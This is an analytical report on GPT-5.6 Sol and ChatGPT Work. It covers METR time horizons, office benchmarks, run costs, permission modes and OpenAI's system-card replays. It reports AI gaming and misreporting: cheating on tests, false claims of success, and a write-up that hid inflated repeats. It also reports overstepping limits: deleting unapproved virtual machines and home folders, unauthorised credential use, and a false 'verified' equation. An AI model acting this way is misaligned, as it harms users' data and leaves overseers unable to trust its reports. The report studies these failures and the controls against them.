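The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

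Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how hard tasks are for an AI, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes, and almost linear elsewhere. So moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

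METR also ran short of tasks hard enough for the strongest models. By the spring, small choices in the analysis were having larger effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

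### The test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested Sol before its general release and encountered this limit, but Sol's cheating was a worse problem. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some cases Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same harness.

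The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains the implausible upper limit of 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes gives a number far outside the range the tasks can measure.

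For someone deciding what to give Work, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three estimates, because a manager who asks for a reconciled budget doesn't want a file that merely passes the check. But it could understate what Sol can do, since it counts cheating as failure and a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR thinks the prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so Sol may cheat more or less often in Work. OpenAI's own tests of Sol also found overreach, a related problem that these estimates don't account for.

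METR based its overall judgment on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

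eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges...* (2026) makes the point that matters most for the "hours" claim: none of this shows that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work. It doesn't show that Sol can't run for hours either, since METR wasn't measuring that. METR also tested the model on software problems, not ChatGPT Work on office ones.

### Newer models

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

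*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, three or four times METR's figure for Sol, but the two aren't directly comparable because METR changed the tasks in between and its figure for Sol was already uncertain. By December, Work ran mainly on the newer GPT-6.2 models.

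The open-ended tasks went less well. In one, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't find a single design useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports progress on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, against "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

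OpenAI found a similar gap when its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, estimates of METR's horizon are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a one-week horizon on METR's tasks probably corresponds to much less than a week of work in an actual job.

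### How errors add up

Longer tasks are harder partly because there are more places to go wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says length matters because agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

Suppose the budget review takes 50 steps, each step has a 99% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. For 100 steps it's 37%, and for 200 it's 13%. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the 50-step job correctly to 95%. A small improvement in the model can therefore make long jobs much more likely to succeed, which may be one reason horizons have grown so fast.

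This calculation is too pessimistic when the agent can catch and fix its mistakes. If a script crashes, for example, the agent reads the error message and tries again. If it catches and fixes four out of five errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50-step job succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 61%.

However, each check can detect only some errors. Recalculating every total won't reveal that the agent opened last year's budget file. If the same model reviews the work, it may repeat its original misunderstanding. Checks work best when they use information from outside the chain of steps, such as a total from the accounting system or an answer from the manager.

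METR's results also suggest that the simple model of random slips is wrong. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the main cause of failure, most of those tasks would have had mixed results. It seems that failure more often depends on whether the task contains something the model can't do. Running such a task again, or for longer, won't help much.

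Evidence on how much checking helps in practice is limited. eWeek describes a July preprint about Leni, an agent system for businesses, which beat its underlying model by 11 percentage points on a spreadsheet test and about 15 on a test of general assistance. Verification alone contributed 1.5 points. Most of the gain came from the harness, specialist models and choosing which model did each task. This is one author's account of one system, but it is a good reason not to assume that checks will catch four out of five errors.

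### What a long run costs

The price of a long run depends mainly on how often the model has to process the earlier conversation again. At each step, the harness resends the whole conversation, including old tool results. Developers pay for all of it, but they get a large discount on text in OpenAI's cache, a temporary store of text the model has already processed.

In a hypothetical run of two and a half hours, Sol makes 100 calls, 90 seconds apart. Each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, half generated by the model and half returned by tools. The history reaches 200,000 tokens, but because the model processes it again at every call, the run uses about 10 million input tokens in total. The table uses the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and assumes that the history stays short enough for the lower of OpenAI's two rates.

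| | Tokens | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, stored in the cache | 200,000 | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Old text, read from the cache | 9.8 million | $3.92 | $0.20 |
| Text the model writes | 100,000 | $2.00 | $0.12 |
| Total | | $6.92 | $0.37 |

Without the cache, the same run on Sol would cost $42. Waiting can also add to the cost, because OpenAI guarantees to keep cached text for only 30 minutes, according to the pricing terms that Willison quotes. If the manager takes two hours to answer a question halfway through the run, the harness may have to store 100,000 tokens again for 50 cents instead of reading them from the cache for 4 cents.

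A run's cost rises faster than its length. With 200 calls instead of 100, the history would be twice as long and the model would reread it twice as often, so the run would cost about $22 before any surcharge, roughly three times as much as with 100 calls. Sol can take in up to 1,050,000 tokens at once, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, but for long histories OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50%. The harness can save money by shortening the history, and programs can save money by keeping large tool results out of it. Extra sub-agents add their own tokens.

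These prices are lower than at launch. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% on 30 July, and put Sol on a promotional rate from 21 August, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. OpenAI guaranteed the promotion only until 21 November. At launch prices, the run on Sol would have cost $9.15.

ChatGPT subscribers pay a monthly fee for an allowance instead of paying these amounts directly, and OpenAI deducts usage according to how much work a task requires. Counting messages, as a chatbot can, wouldn't make sense here because one message might lead to a single call or a hundred. At API prices, three runs like the one above would cost more than a $20 month of Plus, but a Plus user can't work out from this how many runs the allowance covers, because OpenAI sets allowances separately. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6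 Terra* reports that OpenAI left subscription prices and quotas unchanged when it cut API prices in July. In organisations, administrators can set limits for groups, raise them for individuals, and review requests for more credits, which include the user's description of the project.

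## How good the finished work is

At launch, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Work could "turn a goal into finished work". A task is finished if the person who asked for it can use the result without redoing it. A manager who gets two slides on the June overrun might reword a heading, but shouldn't have to open the budget and recalculate the figures.

Several other things can pass for finished work:

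- A polished file. The slides can match the company's template and still use last year's budget.
- A passed benchmark item. Automatic checks cover only what their designers thought of. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper behind the computer-use test, has the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, a driving route passes.
- A claim of completion. An agent can report that it has answered all 12 emails after answering 9.

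Most published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol mix these up in some way, so it matters how each test awards its points.

### Average scores and completed tasks

OpenAI gave the most prominence to *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley. It uses projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed, typically over days or weeks. The agent gets the instructions, the input files and a computer with the right software, but not the expert's output. A program then compares the agent's output with the expert's.

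The scoring usually has two stages. If the job is to program a cutting machine, for example, the checker first tests whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurate the finished part would be. The headline number is the average score over all tasks, and the full-pass rate is the share of tasks that got full marks.

OpenAI gives two averages for Sol on the same page, 53.6 in the text and 52.7 in the table, without explaining the difference. The gap hardly matters, because repeated runs of GPT-5.5 varied by 2 or 3 points at each level of difficulty. OpenAI didn't give a much more important figure, the share of tasks passed in full. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the benchmark's home university, reports that Codex with Sol averaged 53.6 but fully passed only 30.6% of the 152 tasks.

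These two figures imply that Sol averaged about 33 out of 100 on the tasks where it missed full marks. About 31 of every 100 tasks earned full marks, so the other 69 contributed the remaining 23 points of the overall average. Sol therefore wasn't close to full marks on most of the tasks it failed.

Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5, also in Codex, show how much depends on the difficulty of the job:

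| Level | Average score | Full passes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 64.7 | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 36.0 | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 11.2 | 0% |

Longer runs probably wouldn't have helped much. The testers stopped each run after five hours, but only 3.8% of runs across all the agents reached that limit. They traced about three quarters of the failures of another agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge and improvised a script where a professional would have used the proper software.

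OSWorld 2.0 has the same gap between partial and complete success. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using the company's rules, amounts from receipts and a bank account, and the employee's details from an old report. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and results include both the share of points earned and the share of tasks with every checkpoint right.

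OpenAI reported 62.6% for Sol without saying which score this was, but it is the partial score. The 54.8% that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 4.8 matches that model's partial score in the benchmark's paper, where it completed 20.6% of tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, confirms this on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with a separate run in which Sol earned 62.72% of the points and completed 27.34% of the tasks. Sol therefore got about half the points on the tasks it didn't finish.

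The completion rate is the better measure of finished work, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses it in its chart of the benchmark. A half-correct expense claim still has some value if the employee can see which half is right.

Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Sol came out too late for that analysis. The agents lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They rarely had trouble clicking the right button. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

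### One wrong record

AutomationBench gives no partial credit. Zapier, a company that connects business software, developed it to test whether an agent leaves the right data in the right places. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains one task in detail. A salesperson has closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal" and asks the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. To do this, the agent has to:

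1. Pick the correct deal out of three with nearly identical names.
2. Convert €120,000 to dollars. The spreadsheet has two exchange rates, and the newer one, 1.30, gives $156,000.
3. Find the customer's current category, which is Enterprise. An older row has the wrong one.
4. Find an email with the company's rules, which send news of Enterprise deals to the executive team.
5. Notice that the customer's parent company has an unresolved critical support case, so another team needs the message too.

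A program then makes six checks, three of which confirm that the agent did not email the wrong teams. If any check fails, the whole task fails.

Sol completed 18.1% of the tasks in *AutomationBench*, compared with 12.9% for GPT-5.5. Zapier chose difficult tasks and made them harder, so the score doesn't show what share of ordinary office work Sol can do. Shepard and Salimans (2026) say they started with workflows that users of Zapier's own agents had complained about, then added misleading records and hidden rules. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

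Hints also made a large difference. When Shepard and Salimans told models which operations to use, but not what values to enter, even small models scored around 80 to 100%. The models could mostly carry out the operations once they knew which ones to use. Someone using Work can give some hints of this kind by naming the spreadsheet with the current exchange rate, or by saying that the routing rules are in an email.

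Scoring a test more or less strictly can change the result as much as using a new model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a version of AutomationBench that gives credit for each objective met. GPT-5.5 scored 42.1% on this version, more than three times its score in OpenAI's table.

False reports of success may matter more than the scores to someone deciding whether to check the agent's work. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 announced success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. In a typical case, a model asked to update eight sales leads updates only some of them, then writes a summary as if it had done them all. Shepard and Salimans tested these models before Sol came out, so Sol's rate could be lower, but OpenAI also found false reports from Sol in its own safety tests.

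### Winning a comparison

Sol's best office result comes from GDPval-AA, a comparison run by Artificial Analysis that doesn't measure completion. OpenAI developed the tasks with professionals from 44 occupations, and the public set has 220 tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. In one, a sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, monitor and amplifier, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

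Two models do the same task, and a judge picks the better result without knowing which model produced it. In an early version of the test, the judge was itself a language model. Artificial Analysis turns many such comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the standard scale, the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate, with a tie counting as half a win:

```
expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − Sol's rating) / 400))
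```

OpenAI listed Sol at 1,747.8 and GPT-5.5 at 1,493.7. Under the standard Elo formula, that 254.1-point gap gives Sol an expected win rate of 81% against GPT-5.5.

| Opponent | Rating | Sol's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,493.7 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,593.0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,600.1 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,759.6 | 48% |

The result against Fable 5 is roughly a tie. In its own launch-day results, Artificial Analysis (2026) also described the two models' scores as similar.

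An 81% win rate is a big improvement on the previous generation, but it measures how often Sol's work was judged better than GPT-5.5's, not how often it was usable. Suppose each model does the same 100 jobs. Sol produces 20 results that a client would accept, GPT-5.5 produces 5 on other jobs, and both fail on the remaining 75. The judge still has to choose between the failures. If Sol's is better in 61 of those 75, it wins 81 comparisons while finishing only 20 jobs. For example, a judge would prefer a stage plan with one wrongly numbered monitor to one that leaves out the drummer, but the sound crew would have to fix either plan.

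The tests also cover different work. GDPval-AA tasks mostly involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, while AutomationBench tasks involve changing live records in several apps at once. Sol may really be better at the first kind of work.

Appearance could account for some of its wins. Another Artificial Analysis test, AA-Briefcase, uses longer business projects and has a separate rating for presentation. Sol came second overall, behind Fable 5, but had the highest presentation rating of any model. So its files look slightly better than they are, at least compared with Fable 5's. That makes them harder to check, because a reader can't use untidiness as a warning sign.

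### From the model to the product

OpenAI also reported 53% for Sol on Big Finance Bench. The launch page doesn't explain what the tasks are, who grades them or whether partial credit counts, so a finance team can't use the score to estimate how many usable spreadsheets to expect. Sol may have finished about half the tasks, or completed about half of each one. The 43.2% that OpenAI reported on an internal management consulting test has the same problem.

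Even the well-documented scores are for models, not for ChatGPT Work. Agents' Last Exam comes closest to testing Work because it ran Sol in Codex, which uses the same harness. GDPval-AA gave the models a command line and a web browser in Artificial Analysis' own harness, and AutomationBench gave them two tools, one to search for operations and one to carry them out. Work has plugins, skills and a user who can answer questions.

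Differences between harnesses can be large. In OpenAI's tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games meant to measure how well agents learn, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. It scored 38.3% with two settings that ChatGPT and Codex use, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that compresses long histories. The effect on office work may be smaller. On Agents' Last Exam, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among well-built harnesses.

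Ready-made tools seem to help too. On AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% with the standard tools and 12.8% with Zapier's own, which are simpler to use. It reached 14.3% when the testers gave it only the tools each task needed. Work's plugins resemble Zapier's tools, so Sol might do somewhat better in Work than its benchmark score of 18.1%.

Other evidence is less favorable. MBABench 2.0 has 101 expert-written tasks that ask agents to build financial models in spreadsheets. Snorkel AI's site lists OpenAI's newer Astra model at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. That is about 16 tasks against 8, too few to conclude that Codex is twice as good. The site doesn't specify whether "ChatGPT" means Work or Chat, but the 7.9% is the closest thing to an independent score for Work. It is well below Sol's lowest office-work score in OpenAI's launch tables, 18.1% on AutomationBench.

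### Accounts from customers and OpenAI's own teams

OpenAI's case for the product itself rests mainly on testimonials. They describe real jobs, which benchmarks only imitate, but they contain very little measurement.

Angela Ferrante, who runs enterprise marketing at Zapier, says the lead-review system the company built with Work found missed follow-ups and "revealed seven figures in potential sales". Nothing indicates how many of the leads were worth pursuing, or how many an analyst with the same data would have found.

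Zapier also makes AutomationBench, a benchmark on which Sol fails more than 80% of tasks. Both results can be true because a marketing team can correct a dashboard as it builds it, and a list of missed leads is useful even if it's incomplete, whereas one wrong email is enough to fail a task on AutomationBench.

Virgin Atlantic's competitor analysis, which took hours instead of weeks, compared its customers' journeys with those of its rivals. On OpenAI's product page, Nathan Bolt also says that the airline could never have made the comparison this way before. If so, the "weeks" must refer to a different kind of analysis or to an estimate. Virgin's staff also prepared the list of journeys for the agent to follow. Having a person check a sample of the same journeys would show how often Work was right about where a competitor was ahead, but that check is missing. A mistake there could misdirect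 investment and might go unnoticed for months.

OpenAI's account of its own faster month-end close is more convincing on quality, because the books have to balance and the job included verifying the results. A wrong total has a good chance of being noticed within the month. But OpenAI doesn't say how many errors the team corrected, how many turned up later, or how much of the speedup came from other changes made at the same time.

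A fair test would give the same jobs to staff with and without Work, count the time they spend checking and correcting, and have someone grade the results without knowing which staff had used Work. None of these accounts describes anything like that. They are good evidence that some teams find Work useful, but weak evidence of how often its output is ready to use.

### A research problem and a misleading write-up

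In October, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested models on a much harder job, inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on that method. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time (use of the processors that train AI models) and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

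Sol was the only one to make any real improvement. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and counted only changes within the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to.

The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Both noted in their logs that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and it described the method in detail as if the method were new and effective.

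This is one problem at the frontier of research, and failing to match a published discovery is weak evidence about whether Sol can make a budget slide. The misleading write-up is more relevant to office work, because a manager usually reads the agent's summary and not its logs. Owen and Bye could correct the 35% only because they went through the experiments themselves. METR had a similar problem measuring Sol's time horizon, because the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating.

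OpenAI has more encouraging figures for research that doesn't require a new discovery. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that agents could complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

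### Scores for the GPT-6 models

Work now runs mainly on GPT-6.2 models, so Sol's scores understate the quality users get today. There are few direct comparisons because several of the benchmarks have changed since July.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer model | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, full passes | 30.6% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 47.5% | Roughly; the newer score is on version 1.1 |
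| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 65.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% | Probably |
| AutomationBench, completed tasks | 18.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 43.3% | No; the newer score covers only human resources tasks |
| GDPval-AA | 1,747.8 | No OpenAI model in the top 15 | No; the scale has changed |

GPT-6 Astra probably scores about 7 points higher than Sol on OSWorld 2.0. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* suggests a gain of 10 points, listing 72.6% for Astra and 62.7% for Sol. But Steel.dev, which also tracks the scores, notes that OpenAI later published 65.7% for Sol on a subset of tasks that don't need the live internet. OpenAI gave that figure alongside Astra's.

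Neither leaderboard lists Astra's completion rate. In Snorkel AI's table, other models with partial-credit scores between 68% and 74% completed 31% to 39% of tasks, so Astra probably completes about a third. Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher partial-credit score than Astra, at 77.9%.

On AutomationBench, GPT-6.2 Astra leads in human resources, but Google's Gemini 4 models lead in the other five areas, with scores of up to 68%. Models have improved very quickly at this kind of work, since the best one in April completed less than 10% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes its ratings to a different reference model, so a rating of 1,750 is no longer equivalent to the same rating when Sol came out.

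Another Epoch AI study comes closest to measuring finished work in the everyday sense. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the organisation's own office tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had handed it in.

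A high score can still mean a lot of rework, as one of Astra's mistakes shows. In a small experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fixing this one mistake means running the experiment again and rewriting the conclusion.

Fable 5.1 met Epoch's standard on one task, making basic charts. Its first attempt was acceptable most of the time, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

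## Approvals, and actions the user did not ask for

OpenAI's case that people stay in control of ChatGPT Work is that they can redirect it and approve important actions along the way. In practice, control over an agent can mean any of four things:

- Limiting what it can reach. The agent can't open the payroll folder because nobody gave it access. This holds even if the model makes a bad decision, but an agent with very little access can't do much.
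- Asking before it acts. The agent stops and shows the user the email it is about to send. This works only if the user is there and reads it.
- Reviewing the action automatically. A second model decides whether the agent may go ahead. Nobody has to wait, but the second model can be wrong too.
- Inspecting the work afterwards. The user checks the files or replays what the agent did in the browser. This can catch a wrong figure on a slide, but it can't unsend an email.

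### Permission modes on the user's computer

In local mode, the user chooses one of three permission modes. *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide to these modes, explains that each combines two controls. The sandbox sets which files and network resources the agent can use. The approval setting determines when the agent has to stop and who decides whether it can continue.

OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. With this setting, the agent can read and edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands there, but it asks before using the internet or going beyond the workspace.

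"Auto-review" keeps the same boundary, but a second model reviews requests to cross it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what this model should block, including sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for login details, weakening security and destroying data irreversibly. The model doesn't check routine actions that the sandbox already allows. Requests to operate a desktop program still go to the user.

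"Full access" lets the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands that use the internet, all without asking. OpenAI warns in the app that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior". Users have to enable auto-review and full access in the settings before they can select them, and an organisation can block either one.

Some users lost data this way within days of the launch. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted files in what OpenAI called "a handful" of cases, while running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to change $HOME, the variable that stores the location of a user's personal folder, and wiped the folder by accident. OpenAI called it "an honest mistake", said it shouldn't happen even in this mode, and promised extra safeguards. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*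 (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, adds that some people lost entire operational databases. The entry relies on press coverage and its assessment is AI-generated, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A sandbox limited to the project folder would have stopped the agent from wiping the home folder, whatever the model was trying to do. OpenAI sets stricter sandbox limits for its own staff than for its customers. The configuration it published from its internal use of Codex allows only two sandbox settings, one for reading and one for editing within the workspace, so staff can't give Codex full access.

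### What changes in the cloud

These three modes don't apply to cloud tasks. *Securing ChatGPT Work*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, warns that the local sandbox doesn't protect hosted Work, and that hosted Work's sub-agents run where the local approval modes aren't available. Blocking full access on company laptops therefore doesn't restrict cloud tasks.

A cloud task can't wipe the user's laptop, because it runs on OpenAI's machine. Its reach depends mostly on which files the user uploads and which accounts they connect. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings for connected apps:

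| Setting | Reading | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Doesn't ask if the risk is low | Doesn't ask if the risk is low; otherwise may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

The standard settings for a whole account or workspace don't include the last option, but individual apps may offer it. The hosted browser has its own settings. By default it asks before opening each new site, according to Notebookcheck. Even on an approved site, the user still has to confirm bookings and payments one by one.

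### Sending one client email

Suppose that after the meeting, the Solara Health salesperson asks Work to download the security questionnaire from Solara's website, fill it in from the project folder, write an email to the customer's head of information security, and send the email through Gmail. The salesperson has set the Gmail app to "Allow read actions".

| Mode | Downloading the questionnaire | Sending the email |
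|---|---|---|
| Local, ask for approval | The salesperson decides | The salesperson decides |
| Local, auto-review | A second model decides | A second model decides |
| Local, full access | No check | Depends on how the agent sends it |
| Cloud | The browser asks before opening a new site; code may not need to | The salesperson decides |

In all four cases, the agent can fill in the questionnaire and write the draft without interruption. With "Ask for approval", the salesperson then gets a card describing the app and the proposed action, and can deny the action or allow it once.

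With auto-review, the email may go out without the salesperson seeing the final text. OpenAI includes app actions that need approval in the requests auto-review handles. The salesperson asked to have this email sent, which is a good reason for the second model to approve it. The model might stop an email that contains a password, but it's much less likely to detect that the questionnaire promises an audit the company hasn't done.

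Full access removes the local checks, but the Gmail permission is a separate setting, so an approval card may still appear. If the agent used a script and the computer's own mail program instead, the Gmail setting wouldn't apply.

In the cloud, the result depends almost entirely on the Gmail setting. With "Allow all actions", the agent could send the email without asking for approval. With "Allow low-risk actions", it might ask first or refuse, because OpenAI lists sending email among the actions that may need extra review.

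For an important client, it's best for the salesperson to ask for a draft and send it by hand. This takes about a minute and lets them see the exact text and attachment, but it still relies on the agent following the instruction not to send. An organisation can also disable the Gmail app's send action, so that the app can't send anything even if the agent tries to.

### Replaying OpenAI's own coding sessions

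How much these controls matter depends on how often the model does things nobody asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the models, tests this in section 7.2 by replaying coding sessions from inside the company:

1. OpenAI took past sessions, run by GPT-5.5 or by an early version of Sol, and cut each one off at a fixed point.
2. GPT-5.5 and Sol each continued from that point.
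3. Another model imitated the tools, so that nothing real could be deleted. It had a copy of the code as it was at the time, a store of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to connected services.
4. An automated monitor judged each model's last turn, including its written reasoning, and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

The replays were fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the replay 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the replay were a perfect imitation.

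Severity level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a sensible user would probably be surprised by and strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without approval, turning off monitoring and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI hasn't seen Sol take any.

In the simulation, Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI calls the absolute rates low, and says it saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. The internal monitoring makes the finding much harder to dismiss as a product of the simulation.

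OpenAI says this happens because Sol is too eager to finish and tends to assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is partly responsible, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt emphasises persistence. This is awkward for a product marketed on its ability to work for hours, because the persistence that helps an agent work around a broken link can also lead it to work around a restriction. OpenAI says users should supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly over long runs.

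#### The virtual machines and the equation

OpenAI published its monitor's summaries of several real incidents. In one, a user authorised Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

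In another incident, Sol edited a draft research paper to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the summary, Sol knew this was false. When someone challenged it, Sol found that the script inserted the expected answer, which the calculation described in the draft had never produced. In a third incident, Sol used login credentials in a way the user hadn't authorised.

An approval request could have saved the virtual machines, but only if it named them. The user had already agreed to a deletion and would probably have approved a request that said only "delete three virtual machines". Limiting Sol's access to machines 1, 2 and 3 would have been safer, because it could not then have deleted any others.

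No permission mode would have stopped the false equation, because the agent had permission to edit the draft. Finding it required someone to inspect the script. The same goes for a budget slide labeled "reconciled with the ledger" when the agent never opened the ledger.

#### Why office users can't read off their own risk

OpenAI says these results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety outside it. Its staff often use the highest reasoning settings, where Sol is most persistent. They also work with remote machines and credentials, where an agent that exceeds its instructions can do more damage than it could when working on slides.

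But office users aren't necessarily safer. An engineer is more likely than a marketing manager to notice that an agent deleted the wrong machine or skipped a calculation. Office agents also affect other people through emails and shared records, and one message to the wrong client can do more harm than a broken test program. The rate for ChatGPT Work could be higher or lower than in the replay. The direction of the change from GPT-5.5 is more informative than the exact rate, especially since METR also found that Sol cheated unusually often.

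### Better in conversation, mixed in other tests

In a more encouraging test, OpenAI took ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty about 10% less often.

These estimates are rough. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, the simulated rates of misbehaviour typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, which is about as large as the improvement. Comparing two simulations cancels some of that error, but not necessarily all of it. OpenAI also tested many behaviours without adjusting for the chance that some would appear to change by luck.

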